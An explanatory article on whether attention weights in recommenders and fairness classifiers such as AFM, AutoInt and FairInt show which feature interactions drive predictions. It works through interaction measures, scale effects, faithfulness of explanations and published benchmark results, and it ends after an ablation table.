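# Do attention weights reveal which feature interactions drive a model's decisions?

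## Attention weights, feature interactions and what counts as an explanation

Attention is a computation in a neural network that mixes information from some inputs into the network's internal representation of others. The mixing proportions, called attention weights, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes for every case. Language models apply attention to words, while many recommenders and classifiers apply it to features, which are the columns of a table, such as age, occupation or gender. The weights are easy to extract and plot, and people who build these systems often treat a large weight between two features as a sign that the pair drives the prediction or makes it unfair.

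The Adult dataset, a standard test bed in fairness research, describes 48,842 people by 14 features each (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Census Income*, 1996). The task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The features include gender and "relationship", which takes values such as Husband, Wife, Own-child and Unmarried. Suppose that in a classifier trained on this data, the attention weight from gender to relationship averages 0.67, far above the others. Chang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assumption-free Bias Mitigation*, compared such weights across four versions of an income classifier. The mean weight from gender to relationship was lower in the fairest version. They took this to imply that the fairer model treats relationship as less relevant to gender.

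A large attention weight between gender and relationship could have several explanations. The income estimate may depend on particular combinations of the two. The weight may reflect the fact that husbands are men. Or the network may have copied much of the relationship vector into the gender vector and then made little use of it in later layers.

### How a model computes an attention weight

A network cannot do arithmetic on the word "Husband", so it first replaces each feature's value with an embedding, a learned vector. *AutoInt* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2018), a model that estimates the chance that a user clicks an ad or item, looks up a learned vector for each category. For numerical features such as age, it multiplies a learned vector by the number. All the embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so the network can compare an age with an occupation.

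The network then multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices, which gives three projections: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much of feature *k* goes into the representation of feature *m*, it takes the inner product of *m*'s query with *k*'s key. A high inner product means a close match. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

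$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(\langle W_Q e_m, W_K e_k\rangle)}{\sum_{l}\exp(\langle W_Q e_m, W_K e_l\rangle)}$$

Here $e_m$ and $e_k$ are the embeddings, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices, and the sum runs over every feature that *m* can attend to, so the weights from one query sum to 1. The new representation of *m* is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_k \alpha_{m,k} W_V e_k$. Language models usually also divide each score by the square root of the key's dimension, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, but AutoInt does not.

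Suppose three features, gender, relationship and education, have projections of length two. Gender's query is (1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1) for gender, (1, 1) for relationship and (0, 1) for education. The inner products of the query with the keys are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0) for gender, (0, 1) for relationship and (1, 1) for education, gender's new representation is about (0.33, 0.91).

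In full self-attention, every feature serves as the query in turn, so three features give nine weights. Single-query attention uses only one chosen feature as the query, such as a sensitive attribute (a feature like gender or race on which decisions should not unfairly depend). Chang and colleagues use this form and leave the sensitive attribute out of the sum. With the scores above, leaving it out would raise relationship's weight from 0.67 to 0.73, although nothing about relationship has changed.

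A layer usually runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own three matrices. The attention from gender to relationship therefore has a separate value for each combination of head, layer and person, and a single reported figure is an average over some of these. After the last attention layer, AutoInt passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1.

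### What a feature interaction is

In statistics, two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example of the regression $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2$, where the product term is the interaction and the other two terms are separate, or main, effects. More generally, a function has an interaction between two features if it can't be written as the sum of one part that leaves out the first feature and another that leaves out the second.

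For two features that are each either present or absent, a short formula measures this. It is the mixed difference:

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The mixed difference is zero if the two effects add. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example from data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.0095 for smokers only, 0.0067 for asbestos only and 0.0450 for both. Smoking thus raised the risk by 0.0084 without asbestos and by 0.0383 with it. The mixed difference is the gap between these two increases, 0.0299, or about three more cases per hundred people than the separate effects would produce if added together.

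Applying this to a trained model requires choosing what "absent" means. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) compares the actual input with a neutral baseline and evaluates the model at the four corners. Its example of a non-additive function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With corners at −1 and 1, the mixed difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. With corners at 0 and 1, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the function equals x₁ + x₂ everywhere on that square. A zero at one set of corners therefore does not prove that a model is additive everywhere. Whether a pair interacts can also depend on the other features, so it may interact for one kind of person and not for another. Checking every setting of those features takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features.

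### The answer depends on the scale

A classifier's output can be read as a probability, p, or as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the value the network computes just before the sigmoid. Effects that add on the log-odds scale generally do not add on the probability scale, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

Suppose each of two features raises the log-odds by exactly 2, whatever the other one is. On that scale there is no interaction. The mixed difference in probability depends on where the person started:

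| Log-odds with neither feature | Probability with neither, one and both | Mixed difference, log-odds | Mixed difference, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 | 0 | +0.24 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 | 0 | −0.24 |

The same model can yield a positive interaction, a negative one, or none. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" to distinguish it from one contained in the model's coefficients. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) makes the same point about logistic regression, where the coefficient on the product term can be zero while the interaction in probabilities is not.

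In the lung cancer data, even the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. In risk differences, the joint effect of smoking and asbestos exceeds the sum of their separate effects. In risk ratios, smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, but the two together multiply it by 40.9, which is less than the product of about 53. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that if both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale. Someone who reports an interaction without naming the scale has therefore said little more than that both factors matter.

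The best scale depends on the purpose. Tsang and colleagues use the log-odds type of output for classifiers with several classes, which is reasonable for studying how the network combines its evidence. Finding out how many more people get a loan requires probabilities or decisions. An attention weight is a share of a mixture and has no output scale, so a claim that it measures interaction strength is incomplete without the scale on which the interaction is measured.

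### Three meanings of one word

Writers on this subject use "interaction" to mean non-additivity in the model's function, statistical dependence between features in the data, or the routing of information by attention. Much of the disagreement over attention weights comes from switching between these meanings.

Non-additivity is a property of the function, and the mixed difference measures it. Dependence is a property of the data and exists whether or not anyone trains a model. *Feature Selection* (2023), a survey of methods for choosing inputs, uses "interaction" in this second sense, describing it as a measure of dependence that generalises correlation. Either can occur without the other. If a game pays out only when two fair coin tosses differ, the payout is pure interaction even though the coins are independent. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024)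 gives an example without interaction, in which students earn 4 points for doing homework plus 2 for attending a review session. The two features together still predict the points better than their separate performances would suggest, because a correlation between homework and attendance partly hides each one's effect when a predictor uses only one of them.

Many features in the Adult dataset depend on one another. The relationship values "Husband" and "Wife", for example, indicate gender almost by definition. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that deleting the gender column barely changed the classifiers' accuracy or their disparate impact, which compares how often women and men receive the favourable prediction. The classifiers probably inferred gender from the remaining features. A high attention weight from gender to relationship could well reflect the dependence between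 the two features, and an income model could show such a weight even if it only added their effects, with no interaction between them.

The attention formula directly describes routing. A weight of 0.67 means that 67 per cent of the mixture in gender's new representation comes from the relationship value. The weight does not describe what the network does with that mixture afterwards. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), interactions in ordinary feedforward networks arise at hidden units with non-linear activations and then pass through later layers to the output, so their strength depends on the path from the hidden unit to the output as well as on the unit's inputs.

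The terms can shift even within a single paper. Song and colleagues define a combination of features as a non-additive function of those features, and a page later call the attention weight the "correlation" between two features. Chang and colleagues call the weights feature interactions and say that the mean of a weight represents the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the other attribute. Each usage is harmless alone, but together they let a reader infer a correlation from a routing weight, and then a claim about what drives decisions from that correlation, with no evidence offered for either step.

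### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention weight presented as a reason for a prediction is a kind of explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reports the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

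An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misreport what the model relied on. For the same reason, they want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. An analyst already expects gender and relationship to go together, so a heat map that links them looks right, but this is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

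They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, similarly don't require an explanation to be unique. In their view, attention scores provide *an* explanation, even if other weightings give the same output.

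The distinction matters legally in lending. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that US creditors who refuse a loan must state their principal reasons, and that those reasons must reflect the real basis of the decision. They also prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An explanation passes the sufficiency test if the model's score holds up when only the highlighted features remain, and it passes the comprehensiveness test if the score falls when those features are removed. Adult contains redundant features, such as relationship and marital status. Suppose these two carry the same information, and the model's score is 0.9 with either of them and 0.3 with neither. An explanation that names relationship alone then passes the sufficiency test perfectly,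 because the score stays at 0.9 when marital status is removed, but fails the comprehensiveness test completely, because the score also stays at 0.9 when relationship is removed.

### Correlation, intervention and the usual measures

Researchers can check an attention weight against the model's behaviour in two broad ways. They can see whether features with large weights also score highly on another measure of importance, but such agreement is a correlation, and both measures may miss the same things. They can also intervene by deliberately changing one part of the model or input and recording how the output changes. Kadem and Zheng argue that only intervention shows causal influence, and that patterns in the weights are better treated as hypotheses. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021) used intervention on the Adult dataset and found that relationship and marital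 status hurt fairness, which is more informative about the model than the size of their weights could be.

Interventions may reveal little about how a model treats real applicants when they create cases unlike any in its training. The mixed difference for gender and relationship, for example, requires the model's output for a female husband, a combination that the labels all but rule out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and the interventions to be of a kind that the model's training covered.

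Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the cases reduces a model's performance. Integrated gradients credits each input by summing the output's gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. AUC measures predictive performance as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. It suits the Adult dataset better than accuracy does because Adult has about three low earners for every high earner (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*). A model that always predicts a low income is therefore right about 75 per cent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

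The demographic parity gap measures unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The equalized odds gap uses the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Le Quy and colleagues add these two differences, so their gap ranges from 0 to 2. Other papers take the larger difference, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

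Each of these gaps can occur without an interaction. An income model might ignore gender and predict a high income for anyone listed as Husband or Wife. If 60 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women in the data have one of those labels, the demographic parity gap is 45 percentage points, but the mixed difference between gender and relationship is zero on every scale. To call an interaction biased, one needs to show both that the model combines the sensitive attribute with another feature non-additively and that this combination adds to the gap.

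## Recommenders that present attention weights as interaction strengths

A recommender often has to predict clicks for combinations of features that never occurred together in its training data. If it learned a separate coefficient for every pair, it would have no examples from which to estimate most of them. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, got round this by computing each pair's coefficient from the two embeddings:

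$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if a feature value, such as "student", is present and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the value's separate effect, and $v_i$ is its embedding. The model learns the embedding of "student" from every example that contains a student, so it can estimate how "student" combines with a film genre that no student in the data has watched.

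In a factorization machine, when two values are both present, the mixed difference between them is exactly $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$ on the scale of the model's output, because every other term cancels. The model therefore has interaction strengths that can be calculated, even though it contains no attention.

### Learned weights on pairs

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Attentional Factorization Machines*, objected that this model adds up all the pairwise terms with the same weight of 1. The terms already differ in size, since the inner products differ, but useless features produce terms too, and these add noise. Their Attentional Factorization Machine (AFM) therefore learns a weight for each pair. It multiplies the two embeddings element by element, which gives one vector per pair. A small neural network turns that vector into a score, and a softmax over all the pairs in the case turns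 the scores into weights that sum to 1. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + p^\top \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,(v_i \odot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication and $p$ is a learned vector that projects the result to a single number.

Xiao and colleagues interpret $a_{ij}$ as the importance of the interaction in predicting the target. But multiplying out the last term shows that each pair that is present contributes $a_{ij} \times s_{ij}$, where $s_{ij} = p^\top(v_i \odot v_j)$ is the projected product of the embeddings. Because $a_{ij}$ is always positive, it can't show whether the pair raises or lowers the prediction, and a pair with a large weight contributes nothing if its projected product is zero.

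The paper prints both factors for three examples from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings and tags. The task is to predict whether a user applied a given tag to a given film, with a target of 1 for yes and −1 for no. The first example works out as follows:

| Pair | Attention weight | Projected product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and film | 0.34 | −1.81 | −0.62 |
| User and tag | 0.27 | −2.65 | −0.72 |
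| Film and tag | 0.38 | 4.55 | +1.73 |

The user-tag pair has the smallest weight but contributes more than the user-film pair. In the other two examples, the order of the weights matches the order of the contributions, so the weights are of some use as a guide. But across all three examples, the weights range only from 0.20 to 0.42, while the projected products range from −2.65 to 4.68. Most of the difference in contribution between pairs therefore comes from the projected products, which a display of weights would leave out.

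Even the contribution is not the interaction strength in the strict sense. If the tag were absent, the softmax would give the one remaining pair, user and film, a weight of 1, and its contribution would go from −0.62 to −1.81. Working through all four combinations gives a mixed difference of about 4.9 for film and tag, against a contribution of 1.73. (A case without a tag never occurs in this data, so the figure depends on an artificial baseline, but so would any other definition of "absent" here.)

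### AutoInt's interacting layer

AutoInt, the click model by Song and colleagues, replaces the explicit products with full self-attention. Their MovieLens experiment uses seven features: gender, age, occupation, zip code, time of the request, release time and genre. Each head therefore computes 49 weights and gives every feature a weighted sum of the seven value vectors. The layer joins the results of its two heads end to end, adds a projected copy of the feature's previous vector, and applies a ReLU:

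$$e_m^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tilde{e}_m + W_{\text{Res}}\, e_m\big)$$

Here $\tilde{e}_m$ is the joined output of the heads. The second term is a residual connection, which carries information about the original feature past the attention step to later layers. AutoInt has three such layers. After the last one, it joins all seven vectors, takes a weighted sum of their entries and passes the result through the sigmoid.

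Stacking attention layers lets the model represent combinations of more than two features. After the first layer, gender's vector may already combine gender and age. If gender then attends to genre in the second layer, the result can depend on all three. Song and colleagues show that the maximum number of features in a combination grows exponentially with depth, reaching four after two layers and therefore eight after three. However, stacking also makes the feature labels on later layers' weights unreliable. A second-layer weight "from gender to genre" connects two vectors that are already mixtures, so it may also carry information about age or occupation.

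With two heads and three layers, a model produces 294 attention weights for every MovieLens prediction and 9,126 for every prediction on Criteo, a standard advertising dataset with 39 features. A heat map with one cell per pair can show only a selection or an average of these weights. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, which also adds to the computation needed. Chang and colleagues argue that attention over all pairs makes it hard to pick out bias involving one sensitive attribute.

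AFM and AutoInt both compute attention weights for gender and genre but apply them to different things. AFM multiplies its weight by the product of the two features' embeddings, which is already an interaction, while AutoInt multiplies its weight by genre's value vector, which is computed from genre alone. If gender's weight on genre is 0.9 for both men and women, the AutoInt layer may be passing on little more than genre's separate effect. AutoInt also has two weights for the pair, one in each direction, and they can differ. AFM's weighted products go through a single linear projection to reach the output, whereas AutoInt's weighted sums go through a ReLU and, except in the last layer, further rounds of attention. AutoInt therefore has no second factor that one could multiply by the weight to recover the pair's contribution.

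### What became of the accuracy gains

Xiao and colleagues reported that AFM had 8.6 per cent lower root mean square error on a regression task than LibFM, the official implementation of factorization machines. Attention accounts for only part of this improvement, because their own factorization machine, which used a different optimiser and a different safeguard against overfitting, also did better than LibFM. They tested attention more directly by training the model with equal weights, freezing the embeddings and then training the attention network alone, which improved performance by about 3 per cent.

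Song and colleagues later compared the models on click data, and the results for AFM were mixed:

| AUC | Criteo | Avazu | KDD12 | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.7836 | 0.7706 | 0.7759 | 0.8252 |
| AFM | 0.7938 | 0.7718 | 0.7659 | 0.8227 |
| AutoInt | 0.8061 | 0.7752 | 0.7883 | 0.8456 |

People in this field treat a difference of 0.001 as worthwhile, so AutoInt's lead over both was large. The evidence for that lead weakened once others tuned the competing models with equal care. In *BarsCTR*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated 24 models on shared data splits, with about 73 runs per model on average. Plain factorization machines scored higher than AFM in all four of their settings, by 0.0005 to 0.0069. AutoInt+, which joins AutoInt to an ordinary feedforward network, scored lower than a feedforward network alone in three of the four. The plain factorization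 machine reached 0.8086 on Criteo, above AutoInt's original 0.8061, although Zhu and colleagues had also improved the preprocessing.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results. The paper on *ML-DCN*, a click model tested on Pinterest's advertising data, leaves AutoInt out of its comparison because AutoInt gave no consistent gain in AUC in preliminary experiments in the production setting. *Dual-Stream MLP is All You Need for CTR Prediction* (Ou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs on Criteo of 0.8034 for AFM, 0.8138 for AutoInt+ and 0.8152 for its own model, which uses two feedforward networks and no attention weights.

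### Why accuracy does not validate the weights

If learned weights improve the predictions, it is reasonable to infer that the model has found interactions that matter, but not that the weights show which ones they are. The 3 per cent gain in AFM came from changing only the weights, so as a group they do affect the output. However, AUC and root mean square error compare predictions with outcomes, and the parts of a model can contribute in many different ways to the same prediction.

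In the tagging example above, suppose the three weights were one third each and the projected products were −1.85, −2.15 and 5.19. The contributions and the prediction would be unchanged, but a display of the weights would show three equally important pairs. A single AFM might not be able to match every case this way at once, because its pairs share embeddings. But for any one case, both sets of weights give the same prediction, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer either set.

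AutoInt's accuracy also depends on parts that have no attention weights. When Song and colleagues removed the residual connections, AUC on MovieLens-1M fell from 0.8460 to 0.8299, most of the way to the factorization machine's 0.8252. On Criteo it fell much less, from 0.8061 to 0.8033. The residual connections bypass the attention step, so a heat map of attention weights doesn't show them. Ou and colleagues' result suggests that a model with no attention can learn whatever interactions the task requires.

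A model's poor accuracy doesn't make an explanation of it wrong either. Multiplying an attention weight by the projected product for the same feature pair gives the term AFM adds for that pair, even on datasets where a simpler model predicts better.

### Heat maps and case studies

Song and colleagues' evidence for explainability is two heat maps of attention weights from MovieLens-1M. The first shows the weights for a single recommendation, which the model scored at 0.89 and the user liked. They highlight a block that links male, aged 18 to 24, and action and thriller films, and find it very reasonable because young men tend to prefer such films. The second map averages the weights over the whole dataset. They highlight gender with genre, age with genre, request time with release time, and gender with age and genre, and describe these combinations as explainable rules for recommendation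 in this domain.

These maps show where the weights are large, and the patterns are plausible. But it's hard to imagine a map that would have looked implausible, because seven features make 21 pairs and most of them are easy to explain. A large weight between occupation and genre would have looked sensible, and so would one between age and release time, since older viewers may like older films. Request time and release time are also dependent in the data whatever the model does with them, because people can rarely rate a film before it comes out. A cell can also be bright without a strong interaction, because the weights in each row must sum to 1 and so average 0.14 even if the model doesn't use any combination of features.

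*Fi-GNN* (2019), which treats features as nodes in a network, has a similar heat map for Avazu, a mobile advertising dataset. The largest weights include the one between a website's identity and its category, which the paper says makes sense because both describe the site where the ad appears. That is a reason to expect the two features to depend on each other, but not to expect them to jointly affect clicks. In the paper's tests, removing the matrices that transform information as it passes between features hurt accuracy more than removing the attention weights did, and the heat map shows only the weights.

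The ease of finding a story is clearest in Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks for Click-Through Rate Prediction*. Their model, built at Alibaba, attends to other ads rather than to features, and its weights don't have to sum to 1. Their case studies cover three situations:

- The target ad is for a phone, and other ads appear above it on the page. An ad for a phone lens gets a weight above 0.8, while two ads for rival phones get about 0.6. The explanation is that similar ads distract the user, whereas a dissimilar one makes the target stand out.
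- The target is a camera monopod, and the user clicked on other ads earlier. The weights rise with similarity, from 0.52 for a baby car seat to 0.98 for another monopod. The explanation is that someone who clicked a similar ad will probably click this one.
- The target is a camera kit, and the user ignored other ads earlier. The weights again rise with similarity, because someone who ignored a similar ad will probably ignore this one.

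Each account is plausible on its own, but together they are inconsistent about what a large weight means. In the first, it means that an ad helps the target, while in the third it means that an ad is strong evidence against a click. If a large weight meant strong influence in either direction, the rival phones that distract the user should also have had large weights. Had the first pattern been reversed, strong influence could have explained it.

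The practice continues in current systems. In *From Scaling to Structured Expressivity*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe an attention model that ran on Taobao's search advertising. The model learns a number for each ordered pair of features and multiplies the pair's query-key score by it before the softmax. They ask whether the learned patterns align with domain intuition. The number is 0.97 when the candidate item is the query and the user's recent clicks are the key, and 0.23 in the other direction. They conclude that the model "correctly learns the causal structure of recommendation".

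The arithmetic does not support such a strong reading. Because the learned number multiplies a score that may be negative, a large value can lower the attention weight as well as raise it. A value of zero sets the score to zero but doesn't remove the connection. If two other features have scores of −1 and 1, the softmax gives the three weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the supposedly suppressed feature gets more than twice the weight of one of the others. Yan and colleagues found that fixing all these numbers at 1 cut the model's gain in AUC over their baseline from 0.47 to 0.35 percentage points. That supports including them in the model, but it doesn't test whether the pair at 0.97 affects clicks more than the pair at 0.23.

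*tensorFM* (2026) tests its learned interaction strengths, which are not attention weights, rather than relying on intuition. It compares them with mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, in the training data. The correlation is 0.40, so the two share about 16 per cent of their variance. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the strengths agree with the data, not how much each combination of features changes the model's output.

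One could check the example of the young man and the action film directly by running AutoInt four times, with the user's gender set to male or female and the genre set to action or, say, romance. All four combinations are ordinary in film data, unlike a female husband. If changing the genre shifts the log-odds by the same amount for the man and the woman, gender and genre do not interact on that scale in this comparison, however large the attention weight between them.

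## Using attention from a sensitive attribute to find biased interactions

Recommender papers mostly use attention heat maps to illustrate a finished model. Chang and colleagues' framework, FairInt, instead computes attention from a sensitive attribute to the other features to find biased interactions, then trains the classifier to remove the bias. They compared the weights from gender to relationship in income classifiers that are all versions of FairInt.

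The framework addresses two practical problems. Companies often don't know a person's gender or race when their model makes a prediction, and FairRF, an earlier method for that situation, requires users to list the features related to the sensitive attribute. For gender in the Adult dataset, the list was age, relationship and marital status. Chang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts gender from the other features and found that its coefficients did not match this list. That is weak evidence against the list, because a coefficient measures what a feature adds to the prediction beyond the other features. Marital status could get a small coefficient because relationship carries the same information. Still, a method that needs no list would be useful for unfamiliar data, such as hospital records with 50 columns.

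### How FairInt works

FairInt begins with a reconstructor, a four-layer network that estimates the sensitive attribute from the embeddings of all the other features. It is trained to minimise the squared error between its estimate, $\hat s$, and the true value, so training requires the true attribute, although the finished model does not. "Assumption-free" in the paper's title means only that the method does not need a list of features related to the sensitive attribute.

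The estimate then serves as the only query in an attention layer, and the other features supply the keys:

$$a_{\hat s,c} = \frac{\exp(\langle W_Q\, \hat e_s, W_K\, e_c\rangle)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\langle W_Q\, \hat e_s, W_K\, e_{c'}\rangle)}$$

Here $\hat e_s$ is the embedding of the estimate and $e_c$ is the embedding of feature *c*. Chang and colleagues call $a_{\hat s,c}$ the biased interaction score. The layer uses these scores to mix the features' values into a "biased interaction embedding", adds a projected copy of the estimate's own embedding, and applies a ReLU. With one head, which is what they used in their experiments, the result is

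$$\bar e = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c a_{\hat s,c}\, W_V\, e_c + W_{\mathrm{Res}}\, \hat e_s\Big)$$

A single-layer classifier makes the prediction from this representation.

Two penalties discourage unfairness during training. The interaction fairness constraint (IFC) compares $\bar e$ between people whom the reconstructor places in different groups. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The fairness constraint (FC) compares the classifier's cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong its probabilities are, between the same groups. The joint loss is

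$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_1 P_{\text{IFC}} + \lambda_2 P_{\text{FC}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's overall cross-entropy, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstructor's squared error, $P_{\text{IFC}}$ and $P_{\text{FC}}$ are the two penalties, and the two $\lambda$ values set their strength.

This loss has no term for the attention weights. Without the penalties, training changes the weights only in ways that help predict income or reconstruct gender. The penalties discourage any difference between the groups, whichever feature it comes from. FairInt does not treat pairs with high scores differently, so it could reduce bias even if the wrong pairs had high scores.

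The FC penalty isn't a direct penalty on the demographic parity gap either. A classifier that predicted everyone's income correctly would have a cross-entropy of zero for both men and women, and so no penalty. But its parity gap would still equal the real difference between the shares of men and women with high incomes.

### Results on four datasets

Chang and colleagues tested FairInt on four public datasets:

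| Dataset | Cases | Attributes | Field | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 15 | Finance | Gender |
| Law School | 20,798 | 12 | Education | Race |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 17 | Finance | Marital status |
| Diabetes | 101,766 | 50 | Healthcare | Gender |

Their equalized odds gap adds the differences in true and false positive rates, so a gap of 0.0525 could mean differences of 3 and 2.25 percentage points.

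The comparison includes a plain feedforward network, AutoInt and several methods for reducing bias. Prejudice Remover penalises the mutual information between predictions and the sensitive attribute. ARL uses adversarial training to improve results for the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to it. A higher AUC is better, and so is a smaller gap:

| Dataset and measure | Plain network | AutoInt | Plain network with FC | Prejudice Remover | ARL | FairRF | FairInt |
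|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, AUC | 0.9097 | 0.9108 | 0.9065 | 0.8862 | 0.8807 | 0.8358 | 0.8826 |
| Adult, parity gap | 0.1864 | 0.2038 | 0.1729 | 0.1676 | 0.1107 | 0.0343 | 0.1586 |
| Adult, equalized odds gap | 0.1013 | 0.1027 | 0.0552 | 0.0880 | 0.0608 | 0.0797 | 0.0525 |
| Law School, AUC | 0.8921 | 0.8934 | 0.8790 | 0.8804 | 0.8310 | 0.7622 | 0.8829 |
| Law School, parity gap | 0.0386 | 0.0441 | 0.0146 | 0.0121 | 0.0091 | 0.0080 | 0.0077 |
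| Law School, equalized odds gap | 0.0187 | 0.0247 | 0.0061 | 0.0089 | 0.0146 | 0.0176 | 0.0038 |
| Bank Marketing, AUC | 0.9218 | 0.9251 | 0.9178 | 0.9091 | 0.8309 | 0.8158 | 0.9140 |
| Bank Marketing, parity gap | 0.0360 | 0.0389 | 0.0198 | 0.0238 | 0.0099 | 0.0120 | 0.0182 |
| Bank Marketing, equalized odds gap | 0.0545 | 0.0754 | 0.0343 | 0.0303 | 0.0199 | 0.0280 | 0.0249 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.6107 | 0.6152 | 0.6086 | 0.6037 | 0.6021 | 0.6031 | 0.6064 |
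| Diabetes, parity gap | 0.0075 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 | 0.0057 | 0.0039 | 0.0031 | 0.0041 |
| Diabetes, equalized odds gap | 0.0085 | 0.0115 | 0.0063 | 0.0057 | 0.0044 | 0.0038 | 0.0034 |

Compared with the plain network, FairInt cut the parity gap by 15 per cent on Adult, 80 per cent on Law School, 49 per cent on Bank Marketing and 45 per cent on Diabetes. The equalized odds gap fell by 48, 80, 54 and 60 per cent respectively. AUC fell by 0.027 on Adult and by less than 0.01 on the other datasets.

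On Adult, however, the FC penalty achieves most of the improvement in equalized odds without any attention. Adding it to the plain network cut the gap from 0.1013 to 0.0552 and lowered AUC by only 0.0032. FairInt cut the gap by another 0.0027 but lowered AUC by another 0.0239, though it reduced the parity gap about twice as much as FC alone. Chang and colleagues plotted how AUC and fairness trade off as the penalties get stronger, but they compared FairInt's curve with Prejudice Remover's, not FC's, so a stronger FC penalty might have matched FairInt with a smaller loss of AUC. The evidence for FairInt is stronger on Law School, where it had a higher AUC than the plain network with FC and about half the parity gap.

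Chang and colleagues leave ARL and FairRF out of their main comparison because both lost a lot of AUC on Law School and Bank Marketing. That reason doesn't apply to ARL on Adult, where its AUC was within 0.002 of FairInt's. ARL's parity gap on Adult was 30 per cent smaller than FairInt's, and its equalized odds gap was 16 per cent larger.

Unlike AUC, the gaps also depend on the cut-off above which a model predicts a high income. If the cut-off were so high that nobody passed it, both gaps would be zero and AUC would be unchanged. The results tables leave out each model's overall rate of positive predictions, so it's hard to tell how much of a smaller gap comes from treating the groups more alike.

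AutoInt was slightly more accurate than the plain network on all four datasets, but mostly less fair. Its equalized odds gap was 1 per cent larger on Adult and 32 to 38 per cent larger on the others. Its parity gap was 8 to 14 per cent larger on three datasets and 24 per cent smaller on Diabetes. Chang and colleagues attribute this to AutoInt learning biased interactions along with useful ones. They may be right, but they did not examine which interactions AutoInt had learned, and the two networks differ in more than attention. The table also does not show how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so a difference as small as that between 0.1013 and 0.1027 could be chance.

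### Whether the scores detect biased interactions

The main evidence for detection comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. Chang and colleagues kept the attention layer and removed one or both penalties. On Adult, the results were:

| Version of FairInt | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.8885 | 0.1928 | 0.1347 |
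| IFC only | 0.8822 | 0.1658 | 0.0866 |
| FC only | 0.8770 | 0.1635 | 0.0638 |
| Both penalties | 0.8826 | 0.1586 | 0.0525 |

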